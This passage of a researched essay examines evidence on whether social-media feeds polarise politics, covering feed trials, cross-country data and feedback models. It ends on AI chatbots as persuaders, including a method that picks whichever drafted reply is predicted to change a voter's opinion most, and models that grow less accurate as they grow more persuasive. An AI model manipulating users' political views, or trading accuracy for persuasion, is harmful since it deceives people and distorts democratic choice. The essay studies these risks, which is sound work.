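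Another team led by Allcott repeated the test on a larger scale for the 2020 election, with people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving Facebook reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but by too little to meet the threshold Allcott's team had set in advance. The direction matches Gauthier and colleagues' own finding on X, but the support is weak because the result missed that threshold. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* reports small gains in an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, of 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The control group also deactivated, but only for the first of the six weeks.

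In Bosnia and Herzegovina, leaving Facebook seems to have had the opposite effect. In an experiment by Asimovic and colleagues (2021), people who deactivated their accounts for a week ended up with colder attitudes towards other ethnic groups, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a margin of error running from almost nothing to nearly half a standard deviation. One possible reason for the effect is that people who live among their own ethnic group have little contact with others except online. If so, a feed can reduce hostility in one country while increasing it in another, and findings from American Democrats and Republicans may not apply to the divided societies where violence is more likely.

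Researchers can also build their own platform, which gives them full control over its recommendations. Liu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube in 2025 and found that short exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarisation. Stray and colleagues caution that results from simulated platforms may not apply to real ones. A short session also can't test the slower route that Gauthier and colleagues propose, in which people first change whom they follow and are then affected by that change.

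### The experiments compared

In this table, SD means standard deviation, and the last column gives approximate limits based on the reported margins of error or significance tests.

| Experiment | Effect on political attitudes | Persistence | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, 3 months | None detected | Not tested after the change ended | More than 0.03 SD on affective polarisation from removing ranking, but not lasting effects of earlier ranking |
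| Nyhan and colleagues: a third less from like-minded sources on Facebook, 3 months | None detected | Not tested after the change ended | 0.12 SD or more on any of eight attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues: ranking switched on, 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative; no detectable change in affective polarisation | Inferred from followed accounts and from the users who switched off | More than 0.04 SD on partisanship and affective polarisation combined |
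| Gauthier and colleagues: ranking switched off, 7 weeks | None detected | Attitudes and followed accounts stayed much the same | A shift to the left of more than 0.03 SD |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer or more hostile posts on X, 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party | Present the next day; not tested later | Changes of more than 4 to 5 degrees within a week |
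| Stray and colleagues: five alternative rankings on three platforms, 6 months | 0.027 SD less affective polarisation | Present after months of use; not tested after the change ended | An average reduction of more than 0.05 SD |
| Allcott and colleagues (2020): leaving Facebook, 1 month | 0.16 SD lower on a mixed index; no significant change in affective polarisation | Lower use of Facebook afterwards | A large fall in affective polarisation within a month |
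| Asimovic and colleagues (2021): leaving Facebook in Bosnia and Herzegovina, 1 week | About 0.24 SD colder towards other ethnic groups | Not known | That leaving made these participants warmer towards other groups on average |

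## Whether whole countries changed when social media spread

Like companies' A/B tests, the experiments on feeds can miss a change in the whole country's politics, because it reaches both groups. A participant with a calmer feed still talked to friends with ordinary feeds, watched the same television and chose between the same politicians as everyone else.

### What trials on individuals can miss

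A simple model shows the size of the problem. Suppose that a ranked feed adds $d$ to the hostility of each person who uses it. Suppose also that everyone picks up a share $s$ of the average change in the country, through conversation, news coverage and the conduct of politicians. The change in person $i$ is then

$$y_i = d\,x_i + s\,\bar{y}$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the person has a ranked feed and 0 if not, and $\bar{y}$ is the average change across the country. The term $s\,\bar{y}$ is the same for both groups in a trial, so it cancels out and the trial finds $d$. But if everyone in the country has a ranked feed, the average change is $\bar{y} = d + s\,\bar{y}$, which gives $\bar{y} = d/(1-s)$ as long as $s$ is below 1. The share $s$ is a loop gain.

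The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook could have missed an effect on affective polarisation of up to about 0.03 standard deviations. If $d$ is 0.03, the national change is 0.06 when $s$ is 0.5 and 0.3 when $s$ is 0.9. But $s$ could also be zero, or negative if people who see others becoming hostile become more conciliatory in response. At −0.5, the national change would be only 0.02. The trial result would be 0.03 in every case. A small result therefore doesn't rule out a large effect on society, but it gives no reason to assume one.

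Trivedi and colleagues argue more broadly that people, organisations and other algorithms adapt to a new AI system, so tests that treat the world as fixed miss part of what happens after its release. Some of this adaptation takes years, longer than any of the feed trials lasted.

Researchers can get around part of the problem by comparing whole countries, age groups or regions. A comparison between regions, for example, includes effects that spread from person to person within each region. But the internet did not reach regions at random, and places that got it early differ from others in many ways.

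### Twelve countries over four decades

*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) combined 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies. For each person who identified with a party, it took their rating of that party and subtracted their average rating of the other parties, giving larger parties more weight. In the United States, the gap grew from 27.4 points out of 100 in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. Over the whole period, the gap trended upward in six countries and downward in the other six.

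| Country | Points per year, whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.56 | +0.28 | +0.93 |
| Switzerland | +0.51 | +0.68 | +0.04 |
| France | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.51 |
| Denmark | +0.21 | +0.17 | +0.34 |
| Canada | +0.15 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| New Zealand | +0.14 | −0.27 | +0.34 |
| Japan | −0.03 | −0.23 | +0.66 |
| Australia | −0.05 | −0.47 | +0.05 |
| Britain | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
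| Norway | −0.15 | −0.30 | +0.04 |
| Sweden | −0.30 | −0.53 | +0.34 |
| Germany | −0.37 | −0.46 | −0.24 |

The internet spread in all twelve countries, so it can't by itself explain why polarisation rose in some and fell in others. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2020), a nine-country version of the paper, drew this conclusion and favoured explanations more specific to the United States, such as partisan cable news and growing racial divisions.

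The last two columns make me less sure. In eleven of the twelve countries, all but Switzerland, the trend was more upward, or less downward, after 2000 than before. A cause that reached all of these countries after 2000 could produce this pattern. But the evidence for the pattern is weak. Switzerland, Japan and Sweden each have only three surveys after 2000, and the American rise is the only one after 2000 that is statistically distinguishable from zero. Boxell and colleagues chose 2000 as the dividing line, so the table can't show when the change began.

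They then checked whether polarisation rose faster in countries where other things were changing faster. They found no significant link with growth in the share of people getting news online. The strongest link was with rising polarisation among political elites, followed by growth in the non-white share of the population. With only twelve countries, such comparisons are weak evidence for or against any cause. Politicians may also have moved apart because their voters did.

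The American rise of 0.93 points a year adds up to about 0.7 standard deviations over twenty years. In the model above, a direct effect of 0.03 standard deviations could explain all of that rise only if $s$, the strength of spillovers between people, were about 0.96. It could explain a tenth of the rise if $s$ were about 0.57. Years with a ranked feed may have a larger direct effect than three months without one, in which case $s$ could be lower.

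### Older Americans

Another way to look for an effect is to compare heavy internet users with people who hardly use the internet. *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) compares age groups, using American election surveys from 1996 to 2012. Its index combines nine measures of polarisation, including warmth towards each party and how often people voted for the same party for president and Congress. In 2012, fewer than 20% of Americans aged 75 and over used social media, compared with 80% of those aged 18 to 39. Yet the index rose by 0.38 among the older group and by only 0.05 among the younger one.

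The published version, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017), found the same pattern with eight measures and a lower age cut-off of 65. Shapiro told Brown University (2017) that the pattern held from 1996 to 2016. The 2016 presidential election also fits, since *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome* found that Donald Trump, if anything, did better relative to the earlier trend among the groups least active online.

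The researchers raised the main objections themselves. Gentzkow wrote in Stanford's alumni magazine that social media might polarise the young while something else polarises the old. Young people might also pass their hostility on to older relatives, or social media might change what older people see on television. The three economists answered in a piece for the Cato Institute that such differences and spillovers would have to be quite large relative to the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause.

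I think spillover doesn't easily explain away this finding. In the model above, users change by $d + s\,\bar{y}$ and non-users by $s\,\bar{y}$, so non-users should always change less than users. But older people, far fewer of whom are users, changed more than younger people. For the internet to be the cause, older people would have to absorb much more from their surroundings than younger people, perhaps because they watch more television news. Otherwise, some other cause must have affected them.

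Boxell and colleagues also cite evidence on the other side. Lelkes and others compared American states whose laws made it easier or harder to build broadband networks, and concluded that the new media environment was making existing tensions worse. The comparison by age is also mainly a test of the internet in general, because few people of any age used social media for much of the period from 1996 to 2012.

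### The arrival of mobile internet

The largest study of this kind covers 116 countries. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, used the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks on which people could freely browse the web and watch videos. They matched coverage maps with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions between 2008 and 2017. Their basic equation, slightly simplified, is

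$$A_{irt} = \gamma\,G_{rt} + \text{controls} + \phi_r + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{irt}$$

Here $A_{irt}$ is whether person $i$ in region $r$ and year $t$ had confidence in the national government, and $G_{rt}$ is the share of the region's population with 3G coverage. The term $\phi_r$ removes lasting differences between regions, $\tau_t$ removes changes that affected the whole world in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{irt}$ is the unexplained remainder. The controls include income, unemployment and education. The coefficient $\gamma$ then measures whether confidence fell more in regions where coverage was growing faster.

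The estimate of $\gamma$ was −0.063, so going from no coverage to full coverage lowered confidence in government by 6.3 percentage points. Coverage in the average region grew by 39 points over the decade, which implies that confidence fell by about 2.5 points from an average of 51%. In rural areas the fall was 3.5 points. The share of people who thought their government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from an average of 77%.

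Phone companies might have expanded first in places where people were already losing faith in the government. Guriev and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- They looked at regions where coverage jumped by more than 50 points in a single year. Approval of the government fell right after the jump and showed no clear decline before it, though the test could have missed a mild earlier decline.
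- They used lightning, which damages equipment and slows the building of networks for reasons that have little to do with politics. The estimated effect was somewhat larger.
- They tested 2G, which allowed calls and texts but very little browsing. Its spread went, if anything, with higher approval.
- They tested confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet. 3G had no effect on it.

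Together these checks make a good case that 3G lowered confidence in governments, but it is less clear whether that was a harm. The effect appeared only where the state did not censor the internet, and it was stronger where the state controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval. Real corruption scandals also raised perceived corruption more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. Part of the lost confidence therefore came from people finding out what their governments were doing.

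The European election results fit this explanation less well. In 102 parliamentary elections between 2007 and 2018, the average expansion of 3G reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only been learning about bad government, one would expect other opposition parties to have gained too.

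The regional comparison captures some of what the feed trials miss. If one person with a smartphone tells a neighbour about a scandal, both people's answers count towards their region's total. But a change in national television or in a president's behaviour reaches every region at once. When Guriev and colleagues compared only regions within the same country and year, which removes those national changes, the estimated effect shrank. They point out that 3G often reached a whole country at the same time, so this comparison removes some of the real effect. It also removes the effects of unrelated national events that coincided with 3G, and the data can't separate the two.

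### Access and ranking

None of this measures the effect of feed ranking. 3G gave people news sites, videos, messaging apps and social media at once, and the surveys didn't record how anyone's feed was ordered. Guriev and colleagues also include an example that didn't involve an engagement-ranked feed: false stories spread through the messaging app WhatsApp during Brazil's 2018 election.

They also report that the effect of 3G was relatively stable between 2008 and 2017. If ranking were the main cause, the effect might have grown as more platforms adopted it, as Twitter did in 2016. This is only weak evidence against ranking as the main cause, since YouTube was ranking videos well before then.

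Earlier studies summarised by Guriev and colleagues show that communications technology can affect politics even when it doesn't rank content. Between 1998 and 2012, 2G networks in Africa made it easier to protest during economic downturns, though most phones on those networks could do little more than call and text. In Malaysia, high-speed internet helped end a corrupt coalition's 40-year hold on power.

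The best evidence that social media in particular mattered comes from Italy. Broadband at first lowered turnout there without helping any one party, as it did in Germany and Britain. In about 2008, when social media was taking off, broadband began to help the populist Five Star Movement. But the financial crisis began at about the same time and may have made voters more receptive to what they read online.

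### Democracies and autocracies

Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, collected 496 articles published up to September 2021. For the ten most studied political outcomes, they counted how often digital media use was associated with something good or bad for democracy. Use was mostly associated with more political participation, and usually with more political knowledge. It was also associated with lower trust in institutions and with more polarisation, populism and hate. The results were much the same in the 24 articles with causal evidence.

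Most of the benefits appeared in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, while the harms appeared mainly in Europe, the United States and, to some extent, Russia. Part of this difference comes from judging the same effect differently in different places. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues treat a loss of trust in government as bad for an established democracy but note that it may be a necessary step towards ending an oppressive regime. They therefore leave readers to interpret the causal findings from autocracies.

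The review counts the direction of each association but not its size, so a tiny rise in polarisation counts as much as a large one. It defines digital media broadly, from internet access in general to particular social networks. Researchers had registered their plans in advance for only 13 of the 354 associations it counted, and few of the articles reported no effect, possibly because some null results were never published. The review is good evidence that digital media and political trouble often occur together in established democracies, but it can't show how much of the trouble digital media caused.

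Some newer work fits this picture but doesn't settle the question of ranking. In the introduction to their 2026 paper on X's algorithm, Gauthier and colleagues write that there is substantial and rigorous evidence that internet access and social media have important negative effects. They contrast this with earlier research on feed algorithms, which had found no political effects. A Chinese study, *The impact of internet use in the digital era* (2025), found that people who didn't use the internet trusted the political system more than people who did. China censors the internet heavily, so this seems at odds with the finding that 3G lowers approval only where there is no censorship. But the study compares different people in a single 2021 survey, and people who stay offline may have been more trusting to begin with.

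### How fast the changes came

If feeds can destabilise a society within a few years, some measure of political health should change within a few years of their arrival. Affective polarisation in the United States doesn't fit this well, because it started rising decades before social media was common. Boxell told The Brown Daily Herald (2017) that the measures his team studied had trended upward since 1972. In 2005 only 8% of American internet users were on a social networking platform, according to *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation*.

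The gap between the American parties widened by 0.28 points a year before 2000 and by 0.93 points a year afterwards, a statistically significant difference. Social media could have contributed, but the data include only five American surveys after 2000. That is too few to tell whether the faster rise began before social media spread around 2008, during that spread, or with later changes in ranking. Even at the faster rate, the highest of the twelve countries in that period, the gap widens by less than 5 points out of 100 in five years.

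Trust in government can fall faster. Where 3G coverage jumped within a single year, coverage rose by 76 percentage points on average, which would lower confidence in government by about 4.8 points on the main estimate. The Italian surveys from around the time Facebook changed its formula in 2018 suggest that political attitudes can also shift within months, if the new formula caused the shift. Populist parties in Europe gained support more slowly, with left and right together adding about 8 points of the vote over a decade of expanding coverage.

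A fall of 5 points in confidence could make a government lose a close election, but it is far from national breakdown. The average region's 3G expansion over the decade lowered approval by about as much as a rise of 2.2 percentage points in national unemployment. In the years after a sudden jump in coverage, approval stayed lower by roughly the amount expected from the main estimates. That looks more like a one-time drop than a decline that feeds on itself, although only 219 regions had surveys from both before and after the jump.

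## When a feedback loop runs away and what holds it back

Confidence in government fell when 3G arrived and then seems to have stayed near its new level. Other feedback loops turn a small initial change into a large one. Whether a change levels off or keeps growing depends mainly on the loop gain, as a rule with two numbers can show.

### Three outcomes from the same small effect

Let $x_t$ be how far a society has moved from its starting point after $t$ rounds, for instance in standard deviations of affective polarisation. In each round a share $k$ of the change so far carries over, and the feed adds a constant push $s$:

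$$x_{t+1} = k\,x_t + s$$

Here $k$ is the loop gain and $s$ is the push. In the earlier model of feed trials, $s$ stood for the spillover share. The table uses a push of 0.02, a little less than the average effect in the six-month trial by Stray and colleagues.

| Loop gain $k$ | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.040 | Levels off at 0.04 |
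| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.054 | 0.130 | Levels off at 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.066 | 0.319 | Keeps growing |

This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured $k$ for a society, and it isn't clear how long a round would last. One round might take a few days for someone arguing online and several years for a party choosing its candidates.

After one round, the three societies look identical. After three rounds, the second and third differ by 0.012, which is less than the margin of error in any of the feed experiments. A small effect in a short trial is therefore consistent with all three outcomes.

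The gain also determines whether a remedy works. Suppose a government removes the push entirely after ten rounds. Over the next seven rounds, about half of the change disappears if the gain is 0.9, but the change nearly doubles if the gain is 1.1, because it now grows without any push from the feed. Halving the push from the start would halve the long-run total at a gain of 0.9, but at 1.1 the change would still pass 0.3, in the fifteenth round instead of the tenth.

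The pace of change gives some evidence about the gain, $k$. Under a constant push, each round's rise is smaller than the last if $k$ is below 1 and larger if $k$ is above 1. The gap between Americans' feelings towards the two parties widened faster after 2000 than before, which is consistent with a gain above 1, but a growing push would produce the same pattern. A better test would change the feeds of whole towns, chosen at random, and then change them back. If half of the remaining difference between these towns and the others then disappeared each round, the gain would be about 0.5. This test would still miss any feedback that works through national politics, because national politics affects every town.

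### Models with tipping points

The simple rule can't hold forever, since nobody can rate the other party below zero. In more realistic models, feedback weakens as positions become extreme.

Leonard, Lipsitz and colleagues (2021), in *The nonlinear feedback dynamics of asymmetric political polarization*, built such a model of the two parties in the US Congress. Without the term for each party's reaction to the other, their equation for one party is

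$$\tau\,\frac{dx}{dt} = \tanh(\alpha x) - x + b$$

where $x$ is the party's distance from the political centre and $\tau$ sets the pace of change. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of self-reinforcement, as when extreme party leaders back challengers against their moderate colleagues. The term $-x$ pulls the party back to the centre, and $b$ is a constant pull away from it. The function $\tanh(\alpha x)$ is close to $\alpha x$ when $x$ is small but never exceeds 1. Near the centre, in time steps of length $\tau$, the equation therefore reduces to the simple rule, with $\alpha$ as the gain and $b$ as the push.

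Leonard and colleagues started both parties 0.3 from the centre with a $b$ of 0.01. With the gain $\alpha$ at 0.9 the parties moved back towards the centre, and with $\alpha$ at 1.1 they moved away from it. Solving the equation gives resting points of about 0.1 and 0.55. A small difference in gain thus produces a large difference in outcome, but in this model even parties past the threshold eventually settle instead of polarising without limit.

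In the next step of the analysis, $\alpha$ changes with public opinion, measured by a yearly index of how liberal or conservative Americans' policy views were. Members of Congress in the model ignore small swings in opinion and respond to large ones. Conservative swings had been larger and longer, so self-reinforcement ($\alpha$) rose faster among Republicans. Their $\alpha$ passed 1 soon after they took the House under Newt Gingrich in the 1990s, while the Democrats' stayed just below 1.

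The main results were not fitted to data. Leonard and colleagues later ran the model with 4,000 combinations of settings and compared the results with congressional voting records from 1979 to 2019. The best run reproduced 80% of the 2019 difference between how far Republicans and Democrats had moved from the centre. The best run of a rival model, in which each party simply reacts against the other, reproduced 57%, and a model without feedback reproduced 45%.

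That is reasonable evidence that polarisation in Congress reinforces itself. It is much weaker evidence that anyone has passed a threshold, because Leonard and colleagues say self-reinforcement is not easily estimated from data. The value of 1 for Republicans comes from the model's assumptions. The model doesn't include social media, and the trend it reproduces began decades before feeds existed.

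Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) asked in *Polarization and tipping points* whether polarisation falls again when its causes weaken. They simulated 100 legislators in two equal parties, with random starting positions on ten issues. Legislators meet in pairs, and one moves towards the other's positions if the two are similar enough and away from them if not. Similarity depends on both party and positions on the issues. The researchers varied the relative weight of these two factors and how much disagreement legislators tolerate.

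For example, suppose two legislators from different parties give party and issues equal weight, and intolerance is set at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance that one moves towards the other is 73% if they are 0.2 apart on the issues but 27% if they are 0.6 apart, so each move apart makes another more likely.

Polarisation in these simulations rises abruptly once party identity passes a critical strength. Weakening party identity to just below that strength then does not reduce polarisation, because the parties now differ on the issues and their members can tell allies from opponents without the party label. With intolerance at 0.1, party identity has to fall far below the original threshold before polarisation subsides. At 0.3, polarisation persists even if party identity falls to zero. This incomplete reversal is called hysteresis.

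Macy and colleagues also tested a shared threat, such as a pandemic, by adding an eleventh issue that everyone at first agrees on. The legislators nearly always reunited if the threat was strong enough and almost never did if it was weak. For threats of intermediate strength, the outcome depended on how polarised the legislators already were and on chance. In one setting, identical legislatures recovered about half the time and otherwise became divided over the threat as well.

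Nobody has fitted this model to data. Macy and colleagues don't claim that it predicts accurately, and say they can't assume that similar tipping points exist for voters or affective polarisation. They leave open whether changes to Facebook's feed could reverse polarisation.

In *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022), Petter Törnberg models polarisation among the public. He assumes that people become more like those they interact with, and that digital media bring them into contact with people far away. When people interact locally, the model produces a stable patchwork of conflicts that cut across one another. A town's Democrats and Republicans might, for instance, be on the same side of a quarrel over a new road. When people interact at a distance, their other loyalties and tastes line up with party, and the country divides into two camps, even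 though each interaction makes the two people involved more alike.

In *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, Törnberg described the paper to Tech Policy Press as a simulation meant to capture a mechanism. It shows that long-distance contact could polarise a society, but doesn't measure how much it has polarised any real one. The mechanism doesn't need engagement ranking, so if Törnberg is right, a chronological feed full of strangers would also sort people into opposing camps.

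An earlier model, in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), has two stable states, one with weak identities and mixed social ties and one with strong identities and uniform groups. Once society has moved to the second state, restoring the earlier conditions does not readily bring back the first. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman, 2025) also finds a sharp boundary between consensus and polarisation. In its model, people polarise whenever they dislike the other group more than they like their own.

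Several quite different models contain thresholds. This makes a threshold in real politics more plausible, but less so than the number of models might suggest, because modellers who study runaway polarisation build in the feedback that can produce it. The best-tested of these models covers only a few hundred legislators. A feed could still matter there if it made hostility more rewarding for politicians, which would strengthen the feedback inside the legislature. A feed could then have a large effect on politics with little direct effect on voters, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

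### A platform with simulated users

The tipping-point models leave out most of what happens on a platform. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate 500 users. Each user was based on a profile from an American election survey, which included the person's age, party, religion and interests. Over 10,000 steps, the simulated users wrote posts about news headlines, reposted others' posts and chose whom to follow.

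Echo chambers formed quickly, and about 92% of follows were within the user's own political group. The most popular tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

In Larooij and Törnberg's study, half of each user's timeline came from accounts the user followed. The other half came from strangers, and the platform favoured posts with many reposts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. Their claim that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms therefore isn't quite right.

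The fairer test is the version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order. The echo chambers remained, but attention became much more equal. The most followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and close to 1 when one user has nearly all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. The link between partisanship and influence became stronger, possibly because extreme posts stand out more among ordinary ones.

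These results suggest that echo chambers don't need ranking, since people can create them just by following and reposting those they agree with. The results also support the idea that ranking concentrates attention. They don't show whether ranking makes people hostile, because Larooij and Törnberg measured who followed and reposted whom, not whether anyone's attitudes changed.

The simulated users may not behave like real people. A language model told to act as a Republican from Ohio may act like a caricature of one and follow only Republicans, which would exaggerate the echo chambers. Larooij and Törnberg got the same broad patterns with two other language models, but models trained on similar text could share the same stereotypes. They acknowledge the problem of built-in bias and present their findings as a starting point.

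The obvious way to check simulated users is to compare them with real people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Meta, did this for one result. It showed real posts from X to 13,835 simulated users and found that adding news to their feeds increased their engagement with news. A study of human users had found an effect in the same direction, and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. This is some evidence that simulated users can predict engagement with news, but little reason to trust them on whether a year of insults would make someone hate their neighbours.

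### Fatigue and exit

Some restraints don't require a decision by a company or government. People get tired of quarrels and use a platform less or leave it. Once they leave, the feed no longer influences them or receives their clicks.

The effect of people leaving a platform depends on who leaves first. Suppose a platform has 80 moderates who each write one reply a day and 20 partisans who each write four. Partisans then write half of the replies. If 40 moderates leave in disgust, partisans write two-thirds, and a ranker that learns from replies will show more of what partisans like. The platform would have fewer users but angrier arguments, and journalists and politicians could still spread those arguments to everyone else.

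Experiments that paid people to leave found little sign that leaving made them less hostile, and in Bosnia and Herzegovina it seems to have made them more hostile. People who leave because they are tired of politics might respond differently.

Voters provide another restraint. Leonard and colleagues cite research finding that the public behaves like a thermostat, wanting more conservative policy when policy has become too liberal, and vice versa. These shifts in opinion normally pull parties back. But in their model, a party past the threshold responds less and less to public opinion, so the restraint weakens while the feedback loop is running away.

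### Bridging-based ranking and crowd-written notes

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users. One post appeals to 60% of left-wing users and 2% of right-wing users, and another appeals to 25% of each. An engagement ranking puts the first post on top because its average appeal is higher, 31% against 25%. A bridging ranking could instead score each post by its appeal to the less enthusiastic group, which would put the second post on top. Writers would then have a reason to persuade opponents, so this kind of ranking might reduce the gain of the loop as well as the push.

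Other versions use software to score posts for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. When Larooij and Törnberg simulated this kind, it was the only one of their six interventions that substantially weakened the link between partisanship and attention. The share of follows within a user's own group fell only slightly, from about 92% to 87%, and one of the five runs without any intervention had also produced 87%. The scoring concentrated attention on a small number of high-scoring posts. Showing users more posts from the other party had almost no effect.

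The field evidence is better because it includes measures of attitudes. Stray and colleagues tested five rankings, three of which used some form of bridging, and the five together slightly reduced affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues found that demoting hostile posts can also reduce it without any bridging. But Stray and colleagues changed feeds only for scattered individuals, so writers and politicians had no reason to adapt, and the trial couldn't test the main supposed advantage of bridging.

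Crowd-written notes apply the same principle to corrections. On X, volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and a note appears publicly if volunteers who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. A correction that both sides accept may be harder to dismiss as partisan. But a reader can learn that a story about the other party was false and still dislike that party just as much, and notes don't address posts that are true but inflammatory. Evidence that notes reduce false beliefs or slow the spread of false posts therefore would not show that they reduce polarisation. Testing that would mean hiding notes from a random group of users for some months, then comparing how warmly those users and the rest felt towards the other side.

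### The Digital Services Act

The most ambitious legal restraint is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, including those from their algorithms. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025) lists "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security" among these risks. The platforms must also undergo independent audits and offer a recommender that isn't based on profiling the user.

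Enforcement of the Digital Services Act has mostly concerned other things. The first fine, of €120 million, went to X in December 2025 for breaches of transparency duties, including misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate archive of advertisements (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). A preliminary finding against Meta concerns scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

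Two sets of cases relate more closely to the feedback loop. In January 2026 the Commission extended a 2023 investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems, according to its notice *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Cases on TikTok's recommender and on election-related risks were still open in February, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

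The Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed on 6 November 2026. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports, citing European officials, that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The Commission objects to the loop itself, in which the feed recommends more of one kind of video the more a user interacts with it. It suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what users say they want (Khaleej Times, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed*, 2026). TikTok can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

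The harms in the TikTok case are sadness, anxiety, poor body image and eating disorders, not political hostility. A feed that stopped learning from viewing time might also show less political outrage, but the Commission's case doesn't depend on that.

The experiments on Facebook and X give little reason to expect much from the duty to offer an unprofiled feed, because removing ranking for people who already had it did not measurably change their political attitudes. The option might matter more for new users, but they would have to choose it over the default, which most participants in the X study had not done.

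The Act could still help measure the loop gain. If TikTok stopped using viewing time in the EU but not elsewhere, researchers could compare trends in hostility inside and outside the EU. Unlike a trial on individuals, this comparison would include how writers and politicians respond.

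## What changes when AI writes the content as well as ranking it

A feed can only show a user posts that already exist. If none of them would change her mind, a chatbot can write a new message, read her answer and try again.

### A loop inside one conversation

Suppose a voter tells an AI assistant that she opposes a new rail line because it will raise her taxes. The assistant can respond by explaining who will pay for the line, and if she replies that she doesn't trust the government's figures, it can use someone else's. Each exchange takes seconds, whereas a feed that only ranks articles would have to infer her reason from the ones she lingers on, and might take weeks to distinguish a worry about tax from a dislike of trains.

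Li and colleagues call their hypothesis feedback-loop tightening. It involves three features besides the ability to write new replies: the system can work out a person's goals and fears from what she says, it may remember them in later sessions, and it covers many parts of her life. Something she mentions while asking for career advice could therefore affect what it tells her about politics. Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that chatbots influence people more than feeds do.

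An assistant can adapt at three speeds. Within a conversation, it responds to everything the user has said so far. Across conversations, it can look up stored notes about her. Over months, the company can retrain the model on many users' conversations, much as it retrains a feed. Only retraining changes the model, so an assistant can settle into a pattern with one person without being retrained.

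Outsiders can't easily see such patterns. Milli and colleagues could audit Twitter because posts were public and a browser extension could copy people's timelines. Usually only the user and the company can see a private chat. A reviewer who reads one sympathetic reply may find nothing wrong with it, even if the assistant has endorsed the same grievance forty times.

### How well chatbots persuade

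In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Talking to GPT-4.5 moved them by about 10.5 points, while reading a 200-word message it had written in advance moved them by about 7. Being able to respond therefore made the model more persuasive, which fits the idea of a tighter loop. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

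Giving the models information about a participant's views or background added much less, raising the effect by only 0.43 points on average. This direct test, with tens of thousands of people, is better evidence than a debate experiment that seems to show a larger effect. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues report that GPT-4 in that experiment raised the odds of agreement by over 80% when it had personal data, compared with when it didn't. But Li and colleagues describe the same experiment as a comparison with human opponents, and say that it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation.

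The most persuasive approach was to give people a lot of facts. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But they were also less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the instruction to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

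Hackenburg and colleagues combined writing with ranking in a chatbot. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. A feed ranks posts in the same way, but by predicted clicks instead of predicted changes of opinion. This method raised the effect of a small, freely available model on people's opinions from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build such a system, even if large companies put safeguards on their own models.

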